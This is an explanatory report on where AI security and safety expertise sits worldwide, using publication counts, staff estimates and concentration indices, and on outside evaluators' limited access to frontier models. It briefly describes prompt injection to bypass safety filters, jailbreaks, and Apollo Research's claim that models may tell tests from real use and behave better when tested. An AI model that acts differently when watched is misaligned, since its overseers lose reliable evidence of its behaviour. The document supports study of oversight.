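# Where AI security expertise sits worldwide and what that means for oversight

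## What counts as AI security expertise and how its location is measured

AI security expertise is the skill of finding and judging dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and exploitable flaws in artificial intelligence systems. People with this skill work at AI companies, universities, nonprofit testing groups, consultancies and government institutes. Which countries they work in matters because frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, make claims about how safe their models are, and someone outside the company has to be able to check those claims.

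The question became pressing in 2026. California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The White House preferred to let the industry police itself, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race to settle who would do the checking in the meantime. The candidates included METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and commercial firms that already evaluate AI systems for clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing testing groups were too close to the companies. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and close-knit. If they are right, independent checkers are scarce partly because there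 are few qualified people, so the number and location of those people matter.

### Four kinds of skill

Red-teamers attack a system with permission, to find its failures before others do, and tell the developer which attacks worked. A typical task is prompt injection, which means writing text that gets a language model to bypass its safety filters and produce, say, malicious code. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) treat prompt injection as a prime example of deliberate misuse.

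Model security is the protection of an AI model against theft, tampering, poisoned training data and hostile inputs. Lin and colleagues break any such problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary can use. One task is to find out how much a model's outputs reveal about its design. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rates each possible next word. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an outsider can infer the model's size and parts of its architecture from these. A model security specialist tries this before an outsider does and advises on what the interface should withhold.

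Evaluators test for dangerous abilities to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a client of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, that wanted a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the exploit market. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him. The tester therefore has to know the exploit trade as well as machine learning.

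AI security expertise includes measuring both what a model can do and what it tends to do, which require different methods. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. For example, a model might be able to write an exploit but refuse every request for one. Both measurements matter because refusals are a weak safeguard if they fail under pressure.

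Auditing a company's practices is another kind of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. For example, if a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, an auditor would check the figure against the company's internal records of compute allocation. Auditors would also read governance records and interview staff.

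Auditing is closer to accountancy than to hacking, and an excellent red-teamer may be poor at it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep expertise across AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and they suggest subcontracting or consortia where one organisation cannot supply it all. Any single count of "AI security experts" therefore combines people who often cannot do each other's jobs.

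### Security inside the safety statistics

Most of the available data concern "AI safety", a neighbouring and larger field. Lin and colleagues separate the two by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that random noise may garble, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to detect errors. This works against noise, but an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The damage looks the same to Bob in either case, but the defences use different techniques and often come from people with different training.

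AI security and AI safety overlap, though. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car commits a security breach and causes a safety failure. People also use the terms loosely. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, for example, puts malicious use under safety.

The data sets follow the looser usage. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University maintains the Research Almanac, a dashboard that is the main public source on where AI safety research comes from. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. The definition covers hostile inputs, monitoring, testing and evaluation, explainability, bias and fairness. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and all use of AI to detect network intrusions. Model theft is on neither ETO's list of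 included topics nor its list of exclusions. To identify safety research, ETO labelled a sample of articles by hand and then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords. It kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they applied, and used them to train a classifier that sorted all the English-language AI articles in the database.

Choices about what to count also affect academic reviews. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and mapped which terms occur together. Adversarial attacks and defences formed one of four clusters, which is decent evidence that security work is a recognisable part of the safety literature. But the review searched databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", not "secur", so it could easily have missed a paper on stolen model weights.

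AI safety counts are a rough proxy for security expertise, overstating it in some cases and understating it in others. For example, a country whose safety researchers mostly study fairness will seem to have more red-teamers than it does.

### Three data trails

Specialists leave traces in publications, in jobs and in training programmes.

Publications are the easiest measure to compare across countries, because papers list their authors' institutions. These show where an author works, not the author's nationality. In an example from ETO's *Documentation*, a professor's papers count for the United States while she is at the University of Texas and for Japan once she moves to Tokyo, wherever she was born. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) warns in its technical appendix that listed institutions can also mislead, since authors may hold honorary posts or have moved on.

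The biggest gap is unpublished work. Companies and militaries may never write up their research, and ETO cannot tell how much of it exists. This gap is worse for AI security than for most subjects, because a developer has good reason not to disclose a method that breaks its own safeguards. The Almanac also covers only articles with an English title or abstract, so figures for China need particular care. Articles without affiliation data stay in the world total but may drop out of the country tables, which lowers every country's share somewhat. Reviews that rely on peer-reviewed databases also miss preprints and online forums, where a good deal of AI safety work first appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

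Data cleaning can also change countries' article counts, and therefore their rankings, without any change in their expertise. The National Science Board reports that when US government statisticians removed low-quality journals and conference papers from a large database covering all of science and engineering, India lost about 13% of its articles for 2008 to 2023 and China 7%.

Job data include people who never publish. They come from staff lists, professional profiles, surveys and organisations' own statements, and are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so one full-time tester and two half-time testers make two FTEs. Specialists are hard to define, and two careful headcounts of the same company can differ severalfold just because they use different definitions. Anthropic issued its guidance on safety evaluations under the name of its engineering team, and a search for job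 titles containing "safety" would probably miss engineers who build such tests. A list of AI safety organisations would leave out Booz Allen, the defence and technology contractor, which evaluates AI systems for clients, as Curi notes. A broad label, on the other hand, would include anyone who once wrote a content filter.

Data on training come from the records of fellowships, courses and mentoring schemes. Organisers often know where participants came from and what they did next, so these records can show moves between countries, which a headcount on a single date cannot. They cover only participants, so they miss people who learned the work at a bank's security desk, in an intelligence agency or on an AI developer's staff. Joining a programme shows that someone was interested and passed some selection, but not that they can run an evaluation unsupervised.

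Adding together the records of fellowships, papers and jobs would be a mistake, because a fellow who writes a paper and then takes a job at a testing institute appears in all three. The records are more useful as checks on each other. If a country ranks high on papers and low on jobs, the difference needs explaining.

### Counting papers, concentration and specialisation

Papers with authors in several countries force a choice. Whole counting gives each country one full paper if at least one author works there. Fractional counting divides the paper up:

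Fractional credit for a country = authors from that country ÷ all authors of the paper

A country's total is the sum of its credits over all papers. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) describes whole counting as a measure of participation and fractional counting as a measure of contribution. ETO uses whole counts. The National Science Board uses fractional counts for national output and whole counts for international collaboration, and cautions that the two are not directly comparable.

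In a hypothetical world of three countries, A, B and C, there are ten AI safety papers. Five have authors only from A, and one has authors only from B. The other four each have two authors from A, one from B and one from C. Across all AI topics, the three countries have produced 200 papers, and fractional counting gives 80 of those to A, 20 to B and 100 to C.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
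| AI safety papers, whole count | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| AI safety papers, fractional count | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Share of AI safety papers (fractional) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of all AI papers (fractional) | 40% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Specialisation ratio | 1.75 | 2.0 | 0.2 | n/a |

Whole counting gives each location full credit for every paper it contributed to, so the ten papers add up to eighteen. C took part in 40% of the papers but contributed only 10% of the authorship.

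The concentration index shows how unevenly a total is divided. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one holder's share, written as a fraction of 1. The index is close to 0 when many holders each have a small share and equals 1 when one holder has everything. Competition regulators call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index and usually calculate it from percentages, so the maximum is 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, which scores 2,600, or 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale. The department generally considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800, or 0.18.

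For the three countries, fractional shares give 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Whole counts, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1, give about 0.38. The same ten papers look much less concentrated under whole counting because each country on a joint paper gets full credit for it.

The regulators' thresholds do not apply here because the index can never fall below 1 divided by the number of holders, so even three countries with equal shares would score 0.33. The index depends just as much on what counts as a holder. If seven universities split country A's output equally, while B and C have one institution each, the index is 0.12 across institutions but still 0.54 across countries.

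The specialisation ratio sets a country's weight in AI safety against its weight in AI generally:

Specialisation ratio = (country's share of the world's AI safety papers) ÷ (country's share of all the world's AI papers)

A value of 1 means the country does as much safety work as its AI research output would suggest. Researchers who study research output call this measure the activity index. *Multi-Affiliated Authors Behave Differently across Fields and Host Country Preferences* (2023) credits it to Frame in 1977 and likens it to a measure Balassa proposed for trade in 1965. In the example, B scores highest, at 2.0, with only two papers' worth of work, and C scores 0.2 despite producing half of all AI research.

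A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of how many experts a country has. The ratio is also unstable for small countries. One more solo paper would raise B's from 2.0 to about 2.6. Its maximum is lower for countries with a larger share of AI papers. A, with 40% of all AI papers, would score only 2.5 if it wrote every safety paper in the world, whereas B could reach 10. *A new bibliometric approach to assess the scientific specialization of regions* (2018) mentions theoretical problems of this general kind, which Rousseau and Yang traced in 2012 to the index's mathematical structure. The ratio is best read alongside the raw share and calculated with the same counting method in the numerator and denominator.

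### Having the skill and having access

None of these measures records whether a specialist can access what needs checking. Before release, a frontier model sits on its developer's computers, as do the training records and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues describe how company staff have this access but lack the credibility of a disinterested party, while outsiders who may be disinterested often cannot see enough to judge the risk.

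Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into access to the model itself, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the whole system, including internal signals called activations, and train the model further. Information ranges from almost nothing to details of training data, safeguards and the company's own results. Time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week.

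Skilled testers do worse work when their time and access are tightly limited. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days where they used to get weeks, and that several groups may share one connection with capped usage. Apollo Research (2026) argues for white-box access, saying that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave better when tested. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but Charnock and colleagues cite separate research in which red-teaming with access to the model's internal state gave more robust results than queries alone.

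Developers mostly decide which outside assessors get access. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and supplement a company's expertise "where appropriate". Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on [developers'] good side." In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors with access from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access. The assessors' skills were the same under either arrangement, but the pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Many safety researchers said it fell far short of the promise.

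Access to models can also be distributed differently from skill. In the three-country example, the only frontier developer might be in C and admit testers only from A. Specialists in B, the country with the highest specialisation ratio, would then have to wait to test the public release, whose active safeguards might hide what the model can do.

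## Where the research is published

According to ETO's Research Almanac, American institutions appear on 21% of English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, and Chinese institutions on 12%. No other country has more than 5%. These figures need careful handling because ETO put the American share at 40% only two editions earlier, and because China ranks ahead of the United States when the count includes only articles about attacks on machine-learning systems.

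The classifier ETO uses to decide which articles to count makes a fair number of mistakes. On articles held back for checking, 73% of those it labelled as AI safety were labelled correctly, and it found 80% of the AI safety articles. Staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to build the classifier. Colleagues labelled 256 of these again and agreed with the first label in 75% of cases, which limits how accurate any classifier trained on such labels can be.

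The classifier probably performs worse on the AI literature as a whole. ETO drew some of its hand-labelled articles from conferences and workshops known for safety work, whereas only about 3% of all AI articles in the Almanac carry the safety label. When safety articles are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the articles a classifier flags.

### Shares by country

The Almanac has two country rankings for each topic. One covers all articles, and the other covers only "top-cited" articles, which ETO defines as the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

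| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all | Share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% | outside top ten |
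| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% | 2% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% | outside top ten |

Singapore, with 3%, and South Korea, with 2%, take the places of France and Japan in the top-cited ranking.

The United States has about 1.75 articles for every Chinese one in the full set and about 1.8 among the top-cited, so its lead over China hardly changes, even though the American lead looks larger in the top-cited group. India's position changes most. Its output has grown by far the fastest, but its articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American articles and 36 for Chinese ones. Some of that gap is due to age, because most of India's articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations.

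### How concentrated the output is

Squaring the ten shares in the full ranking and adding them up gives the concentration index:

0.21² + 0.12² + 0.05² + 2 × 0.04² + 0.03² + 4 × 0.02² ≈ 0.07

The same sum for the top-cited ranking is:

0.30² + 0.16² + 0.06² + 0.05² + 2 × 0.04² + 0.03² + 3 × 0.02² ≈ 0.13

Leaving out the smaller countries does little harm. Twenty more countries with 1% each would add only 0.002.

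Overlapping authorship distorts the index more. ETO uses whole counts, so an article with authors in several countries counts in full for each one, but the index requires shares that don't overlap. Articles with no recorded affiliation have the opposite effect, because they lower every country's share. The ten shares add up to 57% in the full ranking and 74% in the top-cited one. Rescaling each set to 100% gives an index of about 0.21 for all articles and 0.24 for the top-cited.

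So most of the apparent doubling, from 0.07 to 0.13, disappears. Top-cited articles probably have more complete affiliation records or more international teams, and either would raise every leading country's share. The rescaled figures are also too high, because they are shares of the ten countries' total, not the world's. It seems safe to say that two countries dominate, and only slightly more among the influential papers than among the rest.

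There is almost no concentration among organisations. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, about 1.1% of the world total of roughly 56,000. Tsinghua University has 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 452 and Stanford 445. The top ten organisations together account for at most 8% of articles and add about 0.0006 to a concentration index calculated across organisations. Tsinghua has the largest share of top-cited articles, at only about 2.6%.

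Google has the most articles of any company, with 363, followed by Microsoft (326), IBM (241), Amazon (194) and Tencent (162). Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, ranks eighth. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the top ten companies, though 76 articles would have been enough to make the list. ETO does not merge subsidiaries or divisions with their parent companies, so it may count papers from "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" separately, and the big companies' totals may be somewhat low.

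This spread matters to anyone planning to recruit evaluators. Closing any one university department would hardly reduce the world's research output, but a rule barring American researchers from working with foreign governments would affect about a fifth of it.

### Specialisation in safety

China publishes far more AI research than the United States. ETO's figures for all AI articles over the same years give China 25% and the United States 14%. The specialisation ratios are therefore:

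- United States: 21% ÷ 14% = 1.5
- China: 12% ÷ 25% ≈ 0.5

Among top-cited articles the American ratio falls to 1.25 (30% ÷ 24%) and the Chinese ratio stays at about 0.5 (16% ÷ 33%).

Comparing the share of each country's AI articles that are about safety avoids the world totals and some of the problem of missing affiliations. In the Almanac, that share is about 4.5% for the United States, 3.9% for Germany, 3.2% for the United Kingdom, 1.5% for China and 1.2% for India. American researchers publishing on AI in English are thus about three times as likely as Chinese researchers to be working on safety, which ETO defines broadly.

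### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

Anyone who lines up the three editions of ETO's data will see what looks like an American collapse.

| Years covered | AI safety articles | US share | China share | US share of top-cited | US articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | about 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | about 13,500 |
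| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 11,829 |

The top row is from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, and the middle row is from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. In both rows, the American article count is the world total multiplied by the American share.

The last column shows that changes in ETO's data must explain part of the fall. Compared with the middle edition, the latest one leaves out 2018 and adds 2024. According to the latest edition, American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019, so this change should have raised the American total. Instead, the total fell by roughly 1,700 articles. ETO must therefore have dropped some American articles, reclassified them or stopped crediting them to the United States.

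In August 2025, ETO updated its underlying sources and its entity resolution model, the software that identifies the institution in an affiliation line and the country it is in. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the resulting affiliation data as more accurate. If so, the older editions credited too much research to the United States, and 21% is the more accurate figure.

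Missing affiliation data could explain some of the American decline. One of ETO's sources is OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined over 13 million articles from major publishers and found that affiliation data had become scarcer, probably because publishers were supplying less of it and partly because of technical faults. ETO has not linked the American decline to this problem, and it uses its own software to process affiliations from several sources, which may fill some of the gaps. Missing data should also have lowered China's share, which held at 12%, although rapid growth in Chinese output could have masked the loss.

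Some of the 19-point decline is real. Chinese output grew more than five times as fast as American output within the latest edition, which uses the same method throughout. It is unclear how much of the decline this explains, and the editions should not be read as a time series.

The United States still leads in specialisation after the revision. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that the United States had 18% of all AI articles in the 2017–2022 data and China had 25%. Their specialisation ratios were 2.2 and 0.5. The American ratio has since fallen to 1.5, while China's has not changed.

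### Research on attacking models

ETO's definition of AI safety includes fairness and explainability, which are only loosely related to red-teaming. The Almanac category closest to AI security is adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a learning system fail and of defences against them. ETO added a page on it in the latest update, and the countries rank in a different order there than they do for AI safety.

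| Field, 2019–2024 | US share | China share | US specialisation | China specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 21% | 12% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 18% | 27% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| AI applied to cybersecurity | 17% | 19% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

India has 12% of adversarial machine learning articles. American output in the field shrank by 9% between 2019 and 2024, while Chinese output doubled. Nine of the ten most prolific organisations are Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. China also leads among top-cited articles, with 32% to America's 26%, although the average American article still receives more citations. In the neighbouring field shown in the table's third row, which includes the use of AI to detect intrusions, ETO puts India level with the United States at 17%.

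China's lead in adversarial machine learning is suggestive, but the article counts are hard to reconcile with ETO's definitions. China has 8,984 articles in that category and 6,772 in AI safety, even though ETO defines AI safety to include adversarial inputs. At least 2,212 Chinese articles, a quarter of the adversarial total, are therefore missing from the safety count. Either the safety classifier misses much security research or the adversarial category is too broad. The category may, for example, include papers on generative adversarial networks, a method of producing synthetic images that has little to do with red-teaming despite the word "adversarial" in its name.

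The count also gives an article on fooling a small image classifier the same weight as one on breaking a frontier chatbot's safeguards. China's 12% share of AI safety articles probably understates its research on attacking and defending models. These data cannot show whether China is ahead of the United States in the skills needed to test frontier models.

### Chinese work beyond the English-language count

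The Almanac's restriction to English titles and abstracts matters most for China. Earlier versions of ETO's database covered Chinese journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to those sources. Including the missing articles would raise China's share of AI safety research, but it would raise China's specialisation ratio only if safety is more common in Chinese-language AI papers than in Chinese authors' English-language ones.

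Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, also tracks Chinese research but uses a much narrower definition than ETO. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding six months, with 11 research groups responsible for a substantial portion. The topics included the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" in language models. ETO's Chinese total averages about 94 articles a month over six years. These figures suggest that most of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research falls outside the frontier work that Concordia tracks.

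Concordia AI also keeps a database of tests. In its review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* reported over 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations and at least three government-backed institutes that had published benchmarks or evaluations for frontier risks. This is better evidence of evaluation skill than a paper count, because somebody had to build each test. The 2024 numbers are old, and Concordia AI released a new edition in July 2026. That month it also launched the second version of the platform it uses to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

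### Safety papers at the main conferences

ETO's data stop at the end of 2024, just as the field was starting to grow quickly. A classification from August 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (misalignment and the risks of frontier models); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Much of what ETO counts as safety therefore falls into the second and third classes. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

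| Conference year | Safety papers | Out of all accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Three-quarters of these safety papers were published in 2025 and 2026, after the period ETO covers. The classification has no breakdown by country, so it doesn't show whether the newcomers work in the same countries as people who published before 2025. The country shares above describe the field when it was much smaller.

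The same model assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has the most papers, with 657. Adversarial robustness has 298 and red-teaming has 286, together a quarter of the total. Safeguards have 199. Tests for dangerous capabilities, which are central to checking a frontier model before release, have only 55 papers in eight years, and biological risk has three.

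Those last figures reflect conference publishing more than expertise. Results of dangerous-capability tests often appear in developers' own documents or evaluators' reports. The classification leaves out reports, blog posts, workshop papers and preprints that no main conference accepted, so one of the world's best evaluators could have no paper in this data set.

A further pass through the full texts looked for links to a fixed list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had one. The order of the organisations depends on what counts as a link:

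| Papers led by the organisation | Papers with any affiliation |
|---|---|
| MATS, 48 | Google DeepMind, 107 |
| Mila, 46 | OpenAI, 74 |
| Google DeepMind, 42 | Anthropic, 51 |

MATS is a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and Mila is an AI research institute in Montreal. A company gets credit for leading a paper only if its own staff led the work, so a paper by a university team with one DeepMind co-author counts for DeepMind in the right-hand column but not the left. The rule for fellowships is looser, and a programme can count as the lead even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. Mila was even credited with leading some papers its members had only co-written or mentored. These rules partly explain the left-hand ranking, but the difference between the columns also reflects how many papers company researchers co-write or mentor while people elsewhere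 lead them. A paper led from outside the companies may therefore still have authors with ties to them.

Funding is more concentrated than authorship. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

Most of the growth has come from people with no recorded link to any organisation on the list. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available full text in 2026. Linked papers account for only about 15% of the increase. The search probably missed around a tenth of affiliations, far too few to change the result.

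Hundreds of machine learning researchers outside the small circle of safety nonprofits and AI companies can get safety papers through peer review at the most selective conferences, so evaluators may not have to come only from that circle. But this count doesn't show how many of these researchers could run an evaluation. A doctoral student who publishes one paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and then moves to another subject counts as much here as someone who has tested models for five years.

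### Companies and universities

Universities write more safety papers than AI companies do, but the companies' papers attract far more citations. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

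Most of the analysis uses fractional counts, which makes the comparison fairer than ETO's whole counts would. By that count, 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. Google DeepMind wrote more safety papers than any of the six universities.

| Generative AI papers, fractional counts | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
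|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The table covers all generative AI research. In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. OpenAI and Anthropic did so with very few papers, which is why they can be missing from ETO's list of leading companies and still influence what other researchers work on.

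A few papers can account for much of a citation total this large. Strauss and colleagues note that their data appear to omit a paper with about 13,000 citations that was written entirely by OpenAI staff. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. Work on widely used products also gets more citations, and citation counts are weak evidence of whether a lab's testers are good.

The sample has other limits. The authors chose six already prominent universities in one country, so the results cannot show how companies compare with universities worldwide. They took Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites, because OpenAlex contained nothing from Anthropic and omits papers that appear only on such sites. They did not do this for Meta, so they probably undercount its output. They also excluded system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model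 and its safety tests, so the figures omit some of the companies' most relevant work on evaluation.

A few institutions or countries also produce much of the research in other fields. In work on AI bias, for example, *Whose fairness?* (2026) attributes 48.7% of first-authored papers to the United States. All these counts miss unpublished work, and the amount they miss may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* also warns that Google and Microsoft may keep much of their cybersecurity research private, for security or competitive reasons. A developer's publication count can therefore fall while its security team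 grows.

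## Where companies and nonprofits employ the specialists

Counting staff by employer can include some of the specialists whom counts of published papers miss. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on AI policy, governance and advocacy. On his figures, frontier developers employed 15% of the technical group. A looser definition of safety work would put their share above 40%, so it is unclear how much of the world's expertise works outside the companies that need oversight.

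### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed technical and non-technical organisations in separate spreadsheets. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then estimated its full-time equivalent staff (FTEs) by intuition. This was harder for companies like Google DeepMind, where most employees do other work, so he used research agendas and papers and tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and about 500 at 49 non-technical ones.

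Some of the figures are probably too low. The table gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 FTEs, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. Other figures are probably too high. The non-technical list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTEs, but a member of its staff guessed that only a quarter of its work was specifically about governing very advanced AI.

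Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for past years. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that figure to more than 100. The reader suggested that he keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years. If he is missing as many today, the true total is 50% to 100% higher than his estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations. But he had also changed his model, which now assumes that every organisation has had its current number of staff since its founding, and so counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. That change raises the estimates for past years without affecting the current one, so the reader's correction is probably too large.

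The same assumption distorts the growth rate. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical staff growing 21% a year, which is likely too low because the early figures are too high. Comparing his 2022 estimate of 300 with the 2025 total gives 26% a year, probably an overestimate since the later list is more complete. At these rates, the technical total would have reached 730 to 760 by late 2026.

Estimates of how many people work on the most serious risks from AI run to a few thousand. Much of the difference between these estimates and McAleese's total comes from people whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organisations. For example, a university researcher who spends half the week on ordinary benchmarks and half on alignment isn't counted in McAleese's tables, even as half an FTE. The many conference papers with no recorded link to a safety organisation suggest that such people are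 common. McAleese's total is best read as a count of people at organisations that specialise in AI safety and on a few teams at large companies.

### Employers by type and city

McAleese sorted organisations by research topic. Sorting his 604 technical FTEs by type of employer instead gives this picture:

| Type of employer | FTEs | Share | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group (15) |
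| Frontier developers | 90 | 15% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15), Meta (5) |
| Training programmes and shared research centres | 83 | 14% | Apart Research (30), MATS (20), Constellation (18) |
| Outside evaluators | 65 | 11% | METR (31), Apollo Research (19), Transluce (15) |
| UK government bodies | 51 | 8% | AI Security Institute (50) |
| AI security specialists | 21 | 3% | Realm Labs (6), Palisade Research (6) |
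| Other research groups and companies | 163 | 27% | Goodfire (29), FAR (15) |

No employer dominates the field. The largest, the UK's AI Security Institute, has 8% of the total, and the concentration index across all active organisations is about 0.03. But most of these people don't test frontier models as their job. Goodfire, for example, is an interpretability company, and several of the smaller groups do mathematical theory. The three outside evaluators had 65 full-time-equivalent staff between them, including some in recruitment, finance and other operations.

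University groups have twice as many people as the evaluators and could in principle supply more testers. But many of their members are probably doctoral students, who would find it hard to pause their thesis work for a week when a developer offers early access to a model.

The specialists are much more concentrated by location than by employer. McAleese gives no locations, but counting each organisation's whole staff at its head office puts about 260 FTEs in the San Francisco Bay Area and 120 in London, together around 60% of the total. The Bay Area has OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Transluce, Goodfire, MATS, Constellation and research groups at Stanford and Berkeley. London has Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute. Some of these organisations have staff in both places, which affects the split between the two areas more than their combined share.

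The technical table has only one obviously Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or under 2% of the total. Yet China accounts for 12% of AI safety articles, and Concordia AI counted 11 research groups there in 2024. McAleese looked for organisations mainly through web searches and an AI research tool, and he asked readers to tell him about any he had missed. The low figure is therefore more likely to reflect gaps in his list than a lack of Chinese specialists. Chinese organisations have a larger share of the non-technical table, with about 7% of the FTEs.

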